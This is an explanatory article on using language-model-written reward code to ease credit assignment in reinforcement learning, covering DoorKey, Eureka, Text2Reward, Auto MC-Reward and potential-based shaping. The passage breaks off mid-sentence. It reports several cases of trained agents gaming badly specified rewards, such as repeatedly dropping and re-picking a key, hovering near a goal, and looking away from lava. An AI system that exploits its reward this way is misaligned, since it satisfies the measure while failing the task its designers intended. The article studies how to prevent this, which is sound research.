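# Using reward code written by language models to improve credit assignment in reinforcement learning

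## Why delayed rewards slow learning, and what reward code can change

Reinforcement learning methods train a program by trial and error. The program (the agent) acts in an environment, receives a number after each action (the reward), and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Learning is slow when the reward comes long after the actions that earned it. If a robot arm makes several hundred movements to finish an assembly and then gets one point, it has almost no evidence about which movements to repeat.

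Since the 1990s, engineers have eased the problem by adding hand-written rewards for intermediate steps. Large language models are a newer source of such rewards. They can turn a description of a task into reward code, a short program that computes a reward, or part of one, from the state of the environment and the agent's action. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning*, list reward designer as one of four roles a language model can play in reinforcement learning, along with information processor, decision-maker and generator.

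### States, returns and values

A state s describes the environment at one moment. An action a is one of the moves open to the agent, and a policy π is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to a final state or a time limit. The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of the rewards from the present step t onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

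G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if the agent takes 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it takes 17. This difference is useful because it favours the shorter route. But with the same γ, a reward of 1 that is 200 steps away adds only about 0.13 (0.99²⁰⁰) to the return at the present step. Randomness in nearer rewards can easily hide a contribution that small.

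Setting γ to 1 removes the shrinkage, but it also removes the incentive that discounting gives an agent to reach a reward sooner. Murphy gives the example of a corridor of a few cells with a reward at one end. An undiscounted agent in the middle cell has no reason to prefer stepping towards the goal over stepping away from it, because it can still reach the goal later for the same total reward.

The value function V_π(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows policy π. Q_π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows π. The advantage, Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Many current algorithms use it to decide which actions to make more likely.

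### DoorKey, a task with one reward at the end

The running example is DoorKey, a small grid task from MiniGrid, a widely used package of test environments. A wall with a locked door divides the grid into two rooms. The agent and a key start in one room, and the agent has to pick up the key, carry it to the door, open the door and walk to a goal square in the other room. In the 8×8 version that *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) describes, the positions of the wall, door, key, agent and goal vary from episode to episode. The agent has seven actions (forward, left, right, pickup, drop, toggle, done) and sees only a 7×7 patch of cells in front of it, according to *Subgoal-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024).

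The agent receives no reward for picking up the key or opening the door. If it reaches the goal after t steps, it receives 1 − 0.9·t/t_max, where t_max is the time limit. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) calculates that, with a limit of 640 steps, the reward is 0.9747 for a direct path of 18 steps and 0.9606 for a path of 28 steps. Wasting ten steps therefore lowers the reward by about 0.014, and the agent gets no indication of which steps were wasted.

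This is the task reward, the signal that defines the task before anyone adds to it. It is sparse, because it is zero at almost every step, and episodic, because the agent receives it once, at the end, for everything it did in the episode. A dense reward, such as a running measure of the distance to the goal, gives information at most steps.

Sparsity and delay often occur together, and people often confuse them. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the two. With delay, the agent's actions may always affect the outcome, but the effect appears late. With sparsity, the outcome is the same whatever the agent does, except in rare cases. DoorKey has both problems. Nearly every sequence of actions earns zero reward, and even in a successful episode the agent picks up the key many steps before it receives the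 reward.

### Two ways of spreading credit

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each action contributed to a later outcome. Marvin Minsky raised it in 1961, and researchers still have not agreed on a single measure of credit. Pignatelli and colleagues treat credit as a function of a context (such as the current state), an action, and a goal. The function outputs the action's influence on reaching that goal, which the agent has to estimate from experience.

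An action can be optimal without influencing the outcome. If the first move of a game settles the final score, every later move is optimal but deserves no credit. Credit also depends on what the agent does afterwards. In DoorKey, picking up the key has no value under a policy that never opens the door, so the value of the pickup changes as the rest of the policy improves.

Most algorithms estimate influence through values, and there are two standard ways to update a value estimate. One-step temporal-difference learning corrects the estimate for a state after every single step, using the reward just received and the current estimate for the next state:

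V(s_t) ← V(s_t) + η·[r_t + γ·V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)]

Here η is the learning rate, a small number such as 0.1. Suppose a table has one entry per state, all starting at zero, and the agent repeats the same successful 18-step path through a fixed DoorKey layout. The first success changes only the entry for the last state before the goal, because every earlier state has a successor whose entry is still zero. Each further success moves the goal reward back about one more state, so the starting state's entry stays at zero until the eighteenth. On a 200-step path, the reward would take 200 successes to reach the starting state.

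The small size of the change is an even bigger problem. For a goal reward of 1, the first non-zero value of an entry k steps from the goal is η^k·γ^(k−1). With η = 0.1 and k = 18, this is less than 10⁻¹⁸, while the correct value is about 0.84. The agent must reach the goal many more times before the entry is useful.

The alternative is to wait until the episode is over and move every visited state towards the return that actually followed:

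V(s_t) ← V(s_t) + η·[G_t − V(s_t)]

One success now changes all 18 states at once. But Murphy notes that the return sums many random rewards from random transitions, so these whole-episode estimates have very high variance, and the agent can learn nothing until the episode ends. The update also credits useless steps. If the agent wanders through DoorKey for 400 steps, it receives 0.44 at the end, and the value of every state along the way, including those on pointless detours, moves towards its discounted share of that reward. A needless turn just before the pickup gets almost the same credit as the pickup. The agent can distinguish the two only by averaging over many episodes, some with the turn and some without.

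One-step updates avoid most of this variance because they replace the unknown rest of the episode with an estimate. The estimate is wrong at first, which introduces bias, and learning can diverge when a neural network replaces the table. Practical algorithms usually look n steps ahead before using the estimate, or average over all such horizons with weights set by λ, so a final reward reaches many earlier states at once. Neural networks also generalise between similar states, which DoorKey's changing layouts make necessary. The counts above therefore describe the simplest case, and a modern agent will not reproduce them exactly. However, a longer horizon brings back some of the variance, and changing λ cannot add information that the reward lacks.

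### Reaching the reward at all

An agent must succeed at least once before it can assign credit for success. It first finds the reward through exploration, which means trying actions whose results it does not yet know. Pignatelli and colleagues use a key-and-door task to distinguish exploration from credit assignment. The first success comes by chance, and exploration must keep producing successful episodes. Once the data include some, credit assignment must identify which actions mattered, so that the next success depends less on luck.

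The same paper cites studies in which three standard algorithms (A2C, DQN and PPO) struggled to learn from a few isolated successes, and in which replaying those successes more often helped a great deal. In those cases exploration had already found successes to learn from, so the failure was in credit assignment. According to the paper, how many successes an algorithm needs before it starts to converge is still an open question.

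A dense reward can help with both exploration and credit assignment, which makes reward code harder to judge. Suppose the agent receives 0.2 for picking up the key at step 6 of the 18. Credit for the first six steps then starts from the pickup instead of having to travel back from the goal, even in failed episodes. The agent also learns to fetch the key, so it spends more time near the door with the key in hand and opens the door by chance more often. A faster learning curve is not enough to tell which of these effects produced it. Counting successful episodes in the run without the added reward gives a rough answer. If there were almost none, the agent mainly lacked exploration. If there were plenty and the policy still did not improve, credit assignment is the more likely problem.

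DoorKey is unusually well suited to intermediate rewards because every solution requires picking up the key and unlocking the door. It is much less obvious which events to reward in tasks where many different routes lead to the goal and no single decision is necessary.

### What the model writes

*Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (Zou, Ren and colleagues, 2019) says that if an agent knew exactly which actions were right or wrong, reinforcement learning would be no harder than supervised learning, where every example comes with its answer. Hand-written rewards are an attempt to give the agent more of this information, but they are tedious to design, and Zou and colleagues say that the ones that are easy to code usually do not work well. A language model might take over the work of writing them.

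A language model can start writing reward code from very little information. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (2026), which covers language-model reward shaping, gives a one-line description of the DoorKey task, "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal", and a function that checks whether the agent is on the goal square. Given such a line and a list of the simulator's variables, a model may write something like the following. The code is an illustration, with reward amounts taken from the hand-designed reward for a dense version of DoorKey in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026).

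```python
def reward(prev, now):
    r = 0.0
    if now.has_key and not prev.has_key:
        r += 0.2                      # picked up the key
    if now.door_unlocked and not prev.door_unlocked:
        r += 0.4                      # unlocked the door
    if now.at_goal:
        r += 1.0                      # reached the goal
    if now.door_unlocked:
        target = now.goal_pos
    elif now.has_key:
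        target = now.door_pos
    else:
        target = now.key_pos
    r += 0.01 * (dist(prev.pos, target) - dist(now.pos, target))
    return r
```

The last term adds 0.01 to the reward for each cell the agent moves closer to its current target and subtracts 0.01 for each cell it moves away. Every step that changes the distance now gives the agent some information.

The code looks sensible, but an agent can collect another 0.2 each time it drops the key and picks it up again. Over 640 steps, that could bring in more than 60 points, compared with roughly 1.6 for solving the task. *Automated Reinforcement Learning* (Refaei Afshar, Vanschoren and colleagues, 2022) notes that added rewards make feedback denser, but a badly specified one changes the task. How much such a mistake affects the agent depends partly on how the training run uses the model's code. There are four main ways to use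 it.

- A whole reward replaces the task reward during training. The function above, used as it stands, is one. The systems Eureka and Text2Reward work in this way.
- A shaping term is code whose output is added to the task reward, which stays in place. For DoorKey one would delete the line that pays 1.0 for the goal and add the rest to the environment's own reward. Some shaping terms have policy invariance, meaning that they leave the set of optimal policies unchanged. The one above does not, because of the key.
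- For a latent reward the model writes a short list of relevant features and leaves the amounts open. In DoorKey these might be whether the agent holds the key, whether the door is open, and how far away the goal is. A separate learning step then fits step rewards that add up to the episode's final reward (return decomposition).
- A reward machine is a finite automaton, a small diagram of stages with rules for moving between them. The DoorKey machine would have a stage for "no key", one for "key in hand", one for "door open" and one for "at the goal", and would pay rewards on the moves from stage to stage.

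In all four, the language model writes the code before training starts, and engineers can show the model the results between runs and ask for a revision. During a run, the code is an ordinary function that performs a few comparisons and subtractions per step, whereas asking the model to judge each step of a million-step run would take a million calls. People can also read and test the function before using any computing time on training.

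The code takes little compute, but it stays fixed while the agent's behaviour changes, so a loophole like the one above remains for the whole run. The code also depends on variables that someone has to supply. A simulator can report the position of a key outside the agent's 7×7 view, but on a physical robot, a camera or another sensor would have to measure it at every training step.

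## Having the model write the whole reward

An agent trained on a reward written entirely by the model never receives the task reward. Engineers therefore keep a measure of real success, called the fitness metric, outside the training run and use it to judge the finished policy. For DoorKey, it could be the share of 100 test episodes in which the agent reaches the goal.

The aim is to find the reward program R that maximizes F(A(R)), where A(R) is the policy that learning algorithm A produces by training on R, and F is the fitness metric. R does not have to resemble F, as long as training on R produces a policy that scores well on F. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) traces this idea to 2009, when Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto distinguished between the reward an agent learns from and the fitness its designer cares about. They tried every reward in a small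 set, and later researchers evolved reward programs through many small changes. A language model can propose better changes because it can read the task description and the code.

### The search loop

1. An engineer describes the task in a sentence or two and gives the model the variables that the code may use. These can come as a written list, as Python class definitions, or as the environment's source code with any existing reward removed.
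2. The model writes several candidate programs from the same prompt.
3. A script runs each program on sample inputs. It discards the ones that crash, or sends the error message back to the model for a correction.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a separate policy on each remaining program, with the same settings and the same number of steps.
5. The script scores every trained policy with the fitness metric.
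6. The script sends the best program back to the model with its score and some statistics from training, and asks for improved versions. Steps 2 to 6 then repeat, usually for a fixed number of rounds.

*A Bird's-Eye View* shows one real round on a button-pressing task from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The model wrote eight reward programs, all of which ran. After a million training steps with each program, the best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst in none. All eight came from the same prompt, so an engineer who asked for only one program could have got the best or the worst.

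Step 4 takes nearly all the computing time because the basic loop trains a policy for every program that runs. Short probe runs and checks on recorded behaviour can remove some candidates earlier.

### Three systems from 2023

The first of these systems did not let the model write free-form code. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, gave GPT-4 a fixed set of reward terms and asked it to fill in the numbers:

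R(s, a) = −Σ w_i · n_i(r_i(s, a, ψ_i))

Each r_i measures a gap, such as the difference between the robot's body height and a target height ψ_i. The function n_i turns the gap into a penalty, and w_i is its weight. GPT-4 first used a template to describe the desired motion in words, then chose the weights and targets.

The 17 tasks covered a simulated four-legged robot and a robot arm with a dexterous hand. For each task, the researchers generated 10 responses and ran each one 50 times. The system reliably solved 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for Code-as-Policies, a baseline in which the model combines ready-made movement skills. However, a planner searched for a good sequence of actions at every control step, so no policy was learning from delayed rewards. The results therefore show that GPT-4 can turn instructions into sensible reward terms, but they provide little evidence about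 credit assignment.

In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a compact description of the environment as Python classes, had it write the reward as free-form code, and trained policies on that code. On 17 manipulation tasks, they compared it with the benchmarks' expert-written rewards and with an adapted version of the Language to Rewards prompt, using five random seeds and learning settings tuned for the expert rewards. GPT-4's code gave similar or better success rates and learning speed than the expert rewards on 13 of the 17 tasks. Policies trained on GPT-4's code also learned six new movements, such as a backflip for a one-legged robot, with success rates of 94% to 100% over 100 attempts each. No expert reward existed for these movements, so the researchers judged success from videos.

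In Text2Reward, running the code and returning error messages to the model cut the rate of faulty programs from 10% to almost zero. Text2Reward then relies on human feedback instead of ranking a batch of candidates with a fitness metric. A person watches the trained policy and comments on it, for example "use the door handles", and the model revises the code. In the best case, fewer than three rounds of comments raised the success rate from 0 to almost 100%.

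*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) automated the whole loop. GPT-4 read the environment's source code and wrote 16 reward programs per round for five rounds. The researchers ran this search five times for each task, producing 400 candidates and nearly as many training runs. This much training was practical because their simulator runs thousands of copies of an environment in parallel on graphics processors.

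The researchers tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot. Twenty of the tasks involved two-handed manipulation. They compared it with the benchmarks' human-written rewards, Language to Rewards, and training directly on the fitness metric, and retrained a policy five times on each final reward. They report that Eureka outperformed the human rewards on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. In the detailed results, it matched or exceeded the human rewards on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks and all nine others. That is 24 of 29, or 83%, so the headline figure appears to include ties.

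The experiment also compared the best reward from a search over 400 candidates with one existing human reward per task. This favored the search, although the learning settings had been tuned for the human rewards. The experiment is good evidence that search with a language model can find strong rewards for simulated robots, but it does not show that GPT-4's first attempt is as good as an expert's.

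### What the code does for credit assignment

Most programs of this kind are weighted sums of a few terms: distances to objects, bonuses for completed stages and penalties for unwanted behaviour. A distance term rewards a movement immediately, so the agent can start updating the values of early states in its first episode, even if it never reaches the goal. In the table-based DoorKey example, the goal reward took 18 successes to affect the values of early states.

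Text2Reward gives an example of a reward with several terms, for a robot that has to push a chair to a marked position. The code subtracts the distance between the robot's gripper and the chair at every step. It adds a bonus of 2 when the gripper is close and the chair is upright, and applies a penalty of 5 when the chair tilts too far. If the robot tips the chair over, the reward drops immediately, so the agent does not have to work out at the end of the episode which push caused the failure.

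If the model leaves out a reward term, part of the task has no reward signal. When Yu and colleagues removed the step in which GPT-4 describes the motion in words, the model often wrote code that rewarded an open drawer but not moving the hand to the handle. An agent learning from that reward would have to find the handle by chance.

The weights are harder for the model to get right than the terms, because a task description rarely specifies how large one term should be relative to another. Suppose the model writes a DoorKey reward that gives 0.05 for every step on which the agent holds the key, and 1 for reaching the goal. The agent then gets more reward for picking up the key and standing still for 200 steps (200 × 0.05 = 10) than for reaching the goal 12 steps after picking it up (12 × 0.05 + 1 = 1.6).

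The agent assigns credit quickly here, but to the wrong behaviour. It learns that picking up the key earns reward. It then learns to avoid the goal, because reaching it ends the episode and stops the rewards.

Discounting does not fix the problem. With γ = 0.99, the direct route has a return of about 1.5 from the moment of the pickup, while holding the key for 200 steps has a return of about 4.3. If the agent delays the goal by one step, it collects one more reward w for holding the key, and the discounted goal reward shrinks by 1 − γ, or 0.01. Waiting gives a higher return whenever w is greater than 0.01, so 0.05 is five times the largest safe value. This limit depends on the discount factor, which is a setting of the learning algorithm and usually does not appear in the task description.

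*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang et al., 2026) reports a similar mistake in DoorKey-8×8. One generated function gave the agent a reward of 0.02 for every forward step, and the agent walked in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes.

### How the search corrects a wrong weight

The fitness metric does not count the reward for holding the key. A policy that stands still with the key gets 10 from its own reward code but has a success rate of zero. Another program in the same batch might give 0.2 once, at the first pickup, and produce a policy that usually reaches the goal. The loop keeps the second program, although its total reward is much lower.

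The search cannot make this choice by comparing the candidates' own rewards, because multiplying every weight in a program by 1,000 makes its total reward 1,000 times larger without changing which behaviour is best. It therefore needs a measure that is the same for all candidates and that their code cannot alter.

The fitness score shows which program did best but not which of its terms to change. Ma and colleagues write that the score "lacks in credit assignment". The search has a problem much like the agent's, because it receives only one number at the end of a whole training run. To give the model more information, Eureka requires each program to return its terms separately, and a script records their values throughout training. In the DoorKey example, the record would show the key-holding term climbing towards 10 while the success rate stayed at zero. The model could then reduce that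 reward or replace it with a one-time bonus.

Removing these records and leaving only the fitness scores lowered Eureka's average normalised score by 28.6% on the nine tasks outside the two-handed set. Ma and colleagues also tested whether revision is better than drawing more first attempts, and found that two rounds of 16 programs beat a single round of 32 on both groups of tasks.

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a larger gap between independent sampling and repeated revision. In its system, LIMEN, the language model writes the reward and also chooses what the agent observes. On medium and hard grid-world tasks, 30 independent samples averaged success rates of 2.1% and 0.8%. With repeated evaluation and revision, the best result was 97% on the medium task and 76% on the hard one. Even the best of the 30 samples was far below these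 results. Some of the gain may come from better observations instead of better rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of revising the reward.

Later rounds usually help less. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests that this is because most programs are weighted sums and later revisions mainly adjust the coefficients. Adjusting coefficients works well for the key-holding mistake but is less useful when the program lacks a term. However, the changes that Ma and colleagues illustrate do include new terms and formulas.

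### Newer search methods

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 changes how the search stores and selects programs. Eureka keeps only the best program from each round. REvolve evolves several populations side by side, RF-Agent explores a tree of revisions, and R* uses model-written critics to refit the numerical parameters. *R²E* (2026) gives the language model three roles (Explorer, Guardian and Evolver), which divide the work between trying new ideas and making careful changes to good programs. It also keeps a pool of the best programs from all rounds. Its conclusion leaves open how to learn from failed programs and when to stop searching.

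These methods are hard to compare from their own papers, because the papers used different tasks, language models and training budgets. *A Bird's-Eye View* reimplements 14 methods in a shared codebase and compares six of them under equal training budgets on four sets of simulated control tasks. REvolve did best on three of the four sets, and no other method consistently beat the rest.

The same study tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

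- keeping the version of the policy that scored highest on its own reward during training
- summarising the feedback before sending it to the model
- using task success as the fitness metric
- showing the model the last four turns of the search history

The researchers then built two new methods by adding a few simple choices to an existing one, and these ranked first and second overall. The ranking held when they left out the tasks they had used for development. An engineer therefore has little reason to start with an elaborate search algorithm.

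### Where the fitness metric comes from

A success check for DoorKey takes one line of code, but tasks like "walk gracefully" or "tidy the desk" may have no good metric. For these, a vision-language model can rate images of the agent's behaviour, as in the system RDA. In the comparison above, RDA was less consistent on tasks with humanoid and assistive robots, where success can depend on a contact force or a speed that is hard to see in an image.

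In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) have the language model write the metrics too. Their system, LEARN-Opt, starts from a written description of the robot and the task. The model proposes a way to measure success, writes code for it, and writes a rule for ranking candidate reward programs. The system repeats this to build three separate evaluators, which choose the best program by majority vote.

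The researchers compared it with Eureka on five simulated control tasks, mainly with gpt-4.1-nano, a small model. Each system ran 10 times per task, with five rounds of eight candidates. The table shows results on four random seeds that the search had not used. "Best" is the best of the ten runs and "mean" is their average.

| Task and measure | Default reward | Eureka, best | LEARN-Opt, best | Eureka, mean | LEARN-Opt, mean |
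|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 4.52 | 3.40 | 5.02 | 5.59 |
| Quadcopter, distance to target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Ant, forward speed (higher is better) | 7.04 | 7.82 | 8.07 | 5.55 | 5.30 |
| Humanoid, forward speed (higher is better) | 5.79 | 5.90 | 5.42 | 3.99 | 4.46 |
| Franka-Cabinet, share of steps with drawer open (higher is better) | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

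The best run of LEARN-Opt beat the default reward on four of the five tasks, but the average run of each system was worse than the default on every task. The researchers picked the best of the ten runs using metrics they had defined by hand. Someone without a metric could not do this and should expect a result closer to the average.

Supplying a hand-written metric during the search made LEARN-Opt more reliable on some tasks. The average speed of the Ant rose from 5.30 to 7.01, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 2.50 to 0.41. Eureka did badly on the drawer task even with a metric. Cardenoso and Caarls attribute this to a gap between the stated objective and the information the model got from the environment's source code.

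A metric supplied by a benchmark can be wrong as well. In a small study for *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of its authors watched videos of trained policies. On the humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. A scripted robot that hopped while facing backwards scored about as well. On a task to scratch a patient's arm, one high-scoring policy pressed with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. The loop optimizes whatever the metric measures, so a better search can make such errors worse.

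### When every candidate scores zero

The loop can improve a program only if some candidates score better than others. On a hard, long task, every trained policy may fail every test, which makes all the scores zero and the choice of a "best" program arbitrary. The search then has the same problem as an agent that never reaches its sparse reward. The training statistics may still show that one agent got closer to the key, but nothing shows that getting closer made success more likely.

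Two MiniGrid tasks in Wang and colleagues' experiments come close to this. In BlockedUnlockPickup, the agent has to move a ball out of the way, fetch a key, open a door and pick up a box. The success rate was at most 0.8%, whether the agent trained with no added reward, model-written code, revised code or a hand-written reward. In MultiRoom-N6, where the agent has to cross six rooms, no method exceeded 0.5%. The hand-written rewards failed too, so the language model was not the only obstacle. The training budget of 3,000 episodes may also have been too small.

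A very low score is much more useful than zero. The first samples on LIMEN's hard grid task averaged only 0.8%, but the search still reached 76%. Too few test episodes can make a low score look like zero. A policy that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 90% chance of failing all of 10 tests, but less than a 1% chance of failing all of 500. Extra tests take far less compute than another training run, so they are worth trying before giving up on a batch.

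An engineer can also give partial scores, such as 0.3 for reaching the key and 0.6 for opening the door. This lets the loop rank failed policies. But the engineer is then choosing intermediate rewards by hand again, and the search may settle on programs whose policies open the door and go no further.

Another option is to start with an easier task. Ma and colleagues wanted a simulated robot hand to spin a pen continuously, but policies trained on this task from the beginning could not complete a single cycle. The researchers first used Eureka to find a reward for turning the pen to random positions and trained a policy with it. They then continued training that policy, with the same reward, on the sequence of positions that makes up a spin. The resulting policy spun the pen for many cycles.

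### Inferring reward code from demonstrations

Recordings of successful behaviour give the search a signal even when no agent has succeeded yet. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, use them to recover reward code without the true reward or a description of the task. The language model sees states from expert recordings and from random behaviour, and writes programs that should give high values to the expert states and low values to the others. The fitness of a program r is

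f(r) = E_expert[log D_r(s)] + E_other[log(1 − D_r(s))]

where D_r(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a|s)). D_r lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the reward, so f is high when the program separates the two groups well. Computing f takes no new training run. The model then receives examples that the program scored badly and revises the code. In some experiments, the researchers also trained an agent on the best program and added its behaviour to the negative examples, which can expose loopholes.

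The method was tested on 20 levels of BabyAI, a set of grid tasks with written instructions. Eight expert recordings per task were enough for it to distinguish expert states from other states almost perfectly on new data. Agents trained on the recovered code often did as well as agents trained on the true sparse reward. Both kinds of agent reached a success rate of 1.00 on OpenTwoDoors, where GAIL, an imitation learning method, reached 0.37 with 2,000 recordings. On OpenMatchingDoor, agents trained on the recovered code reached only 0.35, compared with 0.79 for those trained on the true reward.

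Reward code can get a perfect fitness score without helping with credit assignment. In BabyAI, the researchers counted only the final state of each expert recording as a positive example. A program can therefore score perfectly just by recognising the goal, but its reward is then as sparse as the task reward. The first recovered reward for OpenTwoDoors was correct, but the agent got stuck while learning from it. The researchers then showed the model complete expert recordings with the reward at every state, and asked it to revise the code so that the reward rises steadily along the way. With the revised code, the agent learned faster and solved the task.

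The method needs recordings of the task and a state that code can read easily. Sapora and colleagues report that it did poorly on a simulated humanoid, whose state is a long array of numbers. They expect neural networks to remain better for raw images.

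## Adding a shaping term to the task reward

With a shaping term, the agent receives R′ = R + F at every step, where R is the task reward and F is the output of the reward code. The agent still receives R for finishing the task, even if the code leaves out the goal. However, F can add up to more than R over an episode, in which case the agent gets more reward by collecting F than by doing the task.

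### Plain bonuses in Minecraft

The simplest shaping term is a bonus for an event that seems useful, such as picking up a key. Wang and colleagues note that most shaping in practice takes this form.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Auto MC-Reward*, had GPT-4 write such bonuses for Minecraft, a game in which the agent explores a world made of blocks. In one task, the agent had to find diamond ore underground within 60,000 steps without dying in lava. GPT-4 wrote one function for success and death (sparse) and another for intermediate events (dense). The researchers used only the sign of each output:

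R′ = sgn(sparse) + 0.1·sgn(dense)

GPT-4 therefore did not have to choose any weights. With a second prompt, it reviewed the code for errors up to three times. After training, with a third prompt, it examined the last 32 steps of ten failed attempts and suggested changes.

The early versions of the reward code had loopholes. The first one rewarded the agent for moving, so the agent walked back and forth. GPT-4 changed the code to reward it for visiting new places. The agent still died in lava, so the next version penalised it for keeping lava in view. The agent then looked up or down, which hid the lava but also stopped it from exploring. After a third revision limited the camera angle, the agent learned to turn left or right and continue its search.

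The small weight of 0.1 did not prevent the first loophole. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 on every step adds up to as much as 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, while the reward for finding the ore is 1.

The table gives success rates in percent on three tasks. All the reinforcement learning runs started from a policy trained to imitate recorded play. MineCLIP is a model that scores how well the video matches the task description.

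| Training | Find diamond ore | Approach a tree | Approach a cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.9 | 2.5 | 22.4 |
| Sparse reward | 0.5 | 4.3 | 12.6 |
| MineCLIP reward | 40.5 | 65.6 | 44.9 |
| Auto MC-Reward | 45.2 | 73.4 | 56.3 |

The bonuses helped a lot on the tree and cow tasks. On the diamond task, GPT-4's code without review or revision reached only 35.1%, which is worse than the imitation policy the agent started from. The gain on that task came from the review and the analysis of failures.

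### When hovering beats finishing

A short corridor shows when a bonus becomes too large. The goal is at one end, and reaching it gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. The reward code adds a bonus of b for each step closer to the goal and nothing for a step away.

An agent one cell from the goal can enter it, for a return of 1 + b. It can also step back, step forward and repeat this forever, which earns b on every second step:

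0.9b + 0.9³b + 0.9⁵b + … = 0.9b/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.74b

Hovering is better when 4.74b > 1 + b, which means b must exceed about 0.27. With a discount factor of 0.99, this threshold falls to about 0.02 because later bonuses are discounted less.

Physical tasks have the same problem. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes two cases from the 1990s. A soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate. A simulated bicycle rider rewarded for moving towards a goal learned to ride in small circles.

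One fix is to subtract b for each step away. The agent then receives −b + 0.9b for one loop, a small loss. GPT-4's reward for the tree task in Minecraft used this idea, but it depended only on the sign of the change in distance. An agent could therefore approach a tree in ten short steps, retreat in one long step, and gain 10 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.9. To prevent this, the penalty for retreating has to match the reward the agent received for approaching over the same distance.

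### Potential-based shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a general solution in 1999. The engineer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent the discounted change in that score:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see the effect, add up the shaping rewards from step t to the end of the episode at step N, with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] + γ[γΦ(s_{t+2}) − Φ(s_{t+1})] + γ²[γΦ(s_{t+3}) − Φ(s_{t+2})] + …

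The term γΦ(s_{t+1}) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens to every other potential in the middle of the episode. Only the two ends remain:

total shaping = γ^(N−t)·Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_t)

If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is just −Φ(s_t). The agent is already in s_t when it chooses its action, so every choice loses the same amount. For the optimal values, this gives

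Q′*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

and the action with the highest value is the same as before.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a shaping term of this form leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever Φ is. They also proved that if F has any other form, it changes the best policy for some combination of task reward and transitions. Such a term can still be harmless in a particular task, but someone has to check that it is.

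In the corridor, suppose the potential is 0.5 two cells from the goal, 0.8 one cell away and 0 at the goal, where the episode ends. Stepping back from the last cell earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.35, and stepping forward again earns 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22. Repeating these two steps forever gives a discounted total of −0.8, while entering the goal earns 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Entering the goal is better by 1, the same difference as without shaping.

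The same construction prevents an agent in DoorKey from gaining extra reward by dropping the key and picking it up again. The language model writes only the potential, and an engineer writes the function that turns it into a reward.

```python
def potential(s):                       # written by the language model
    if s.door_unlocked:
        return 0.6
    if s.has_key:
        return 0.2
    return 0.0

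def shaping(prev, now, done, gamma):    # fixed for every task
    next_potential = 0.0 if done else potential(now)
    return gamma * next_potential - potential(prev)
```

With γ = 0.99, picking up the key adds 0.198 to the reward and dropping it subtracts 0.2. After discounting, these amounts cancel exactly, so the agent gains nothing by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key.

### A potential as a first guess at the values

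Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that this kind of shaping has the same effect as giving the learner better starting values. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the result with two learners. Learner A receives the shaping term. Learner B receives only the task reward, but each entry in its table of Q-values starts higher by Φ(s). Suppose both see the same transition. Learner A corrects its entry in proportion to the error

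r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ·max Q_A(s′, a′) − Q_A(s, a)

Because Q_B = Q_A + Φ, this equals

r + γ·max Q_B(s′, a′) − Q_B(s, a)

which is learner B's error. Both tables change by the same amount, so the gap between them is still Φ after every update. The gap is the same for all actions in a state, so the two learners also prefer the same actions.

A good potential therefore helps credit assignment because the DoorKey table in effect starts near the right values instead of at zero. Learning only has to correct the errors in those starting values, rather than carry the goal reward back one state per success. Shaping is convenient for neural networks because they are hard to initialize to a chosen function.

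The ideal potential is the optimal value function V* itself. Zou and colleagues prove that the expected shaped reward is then

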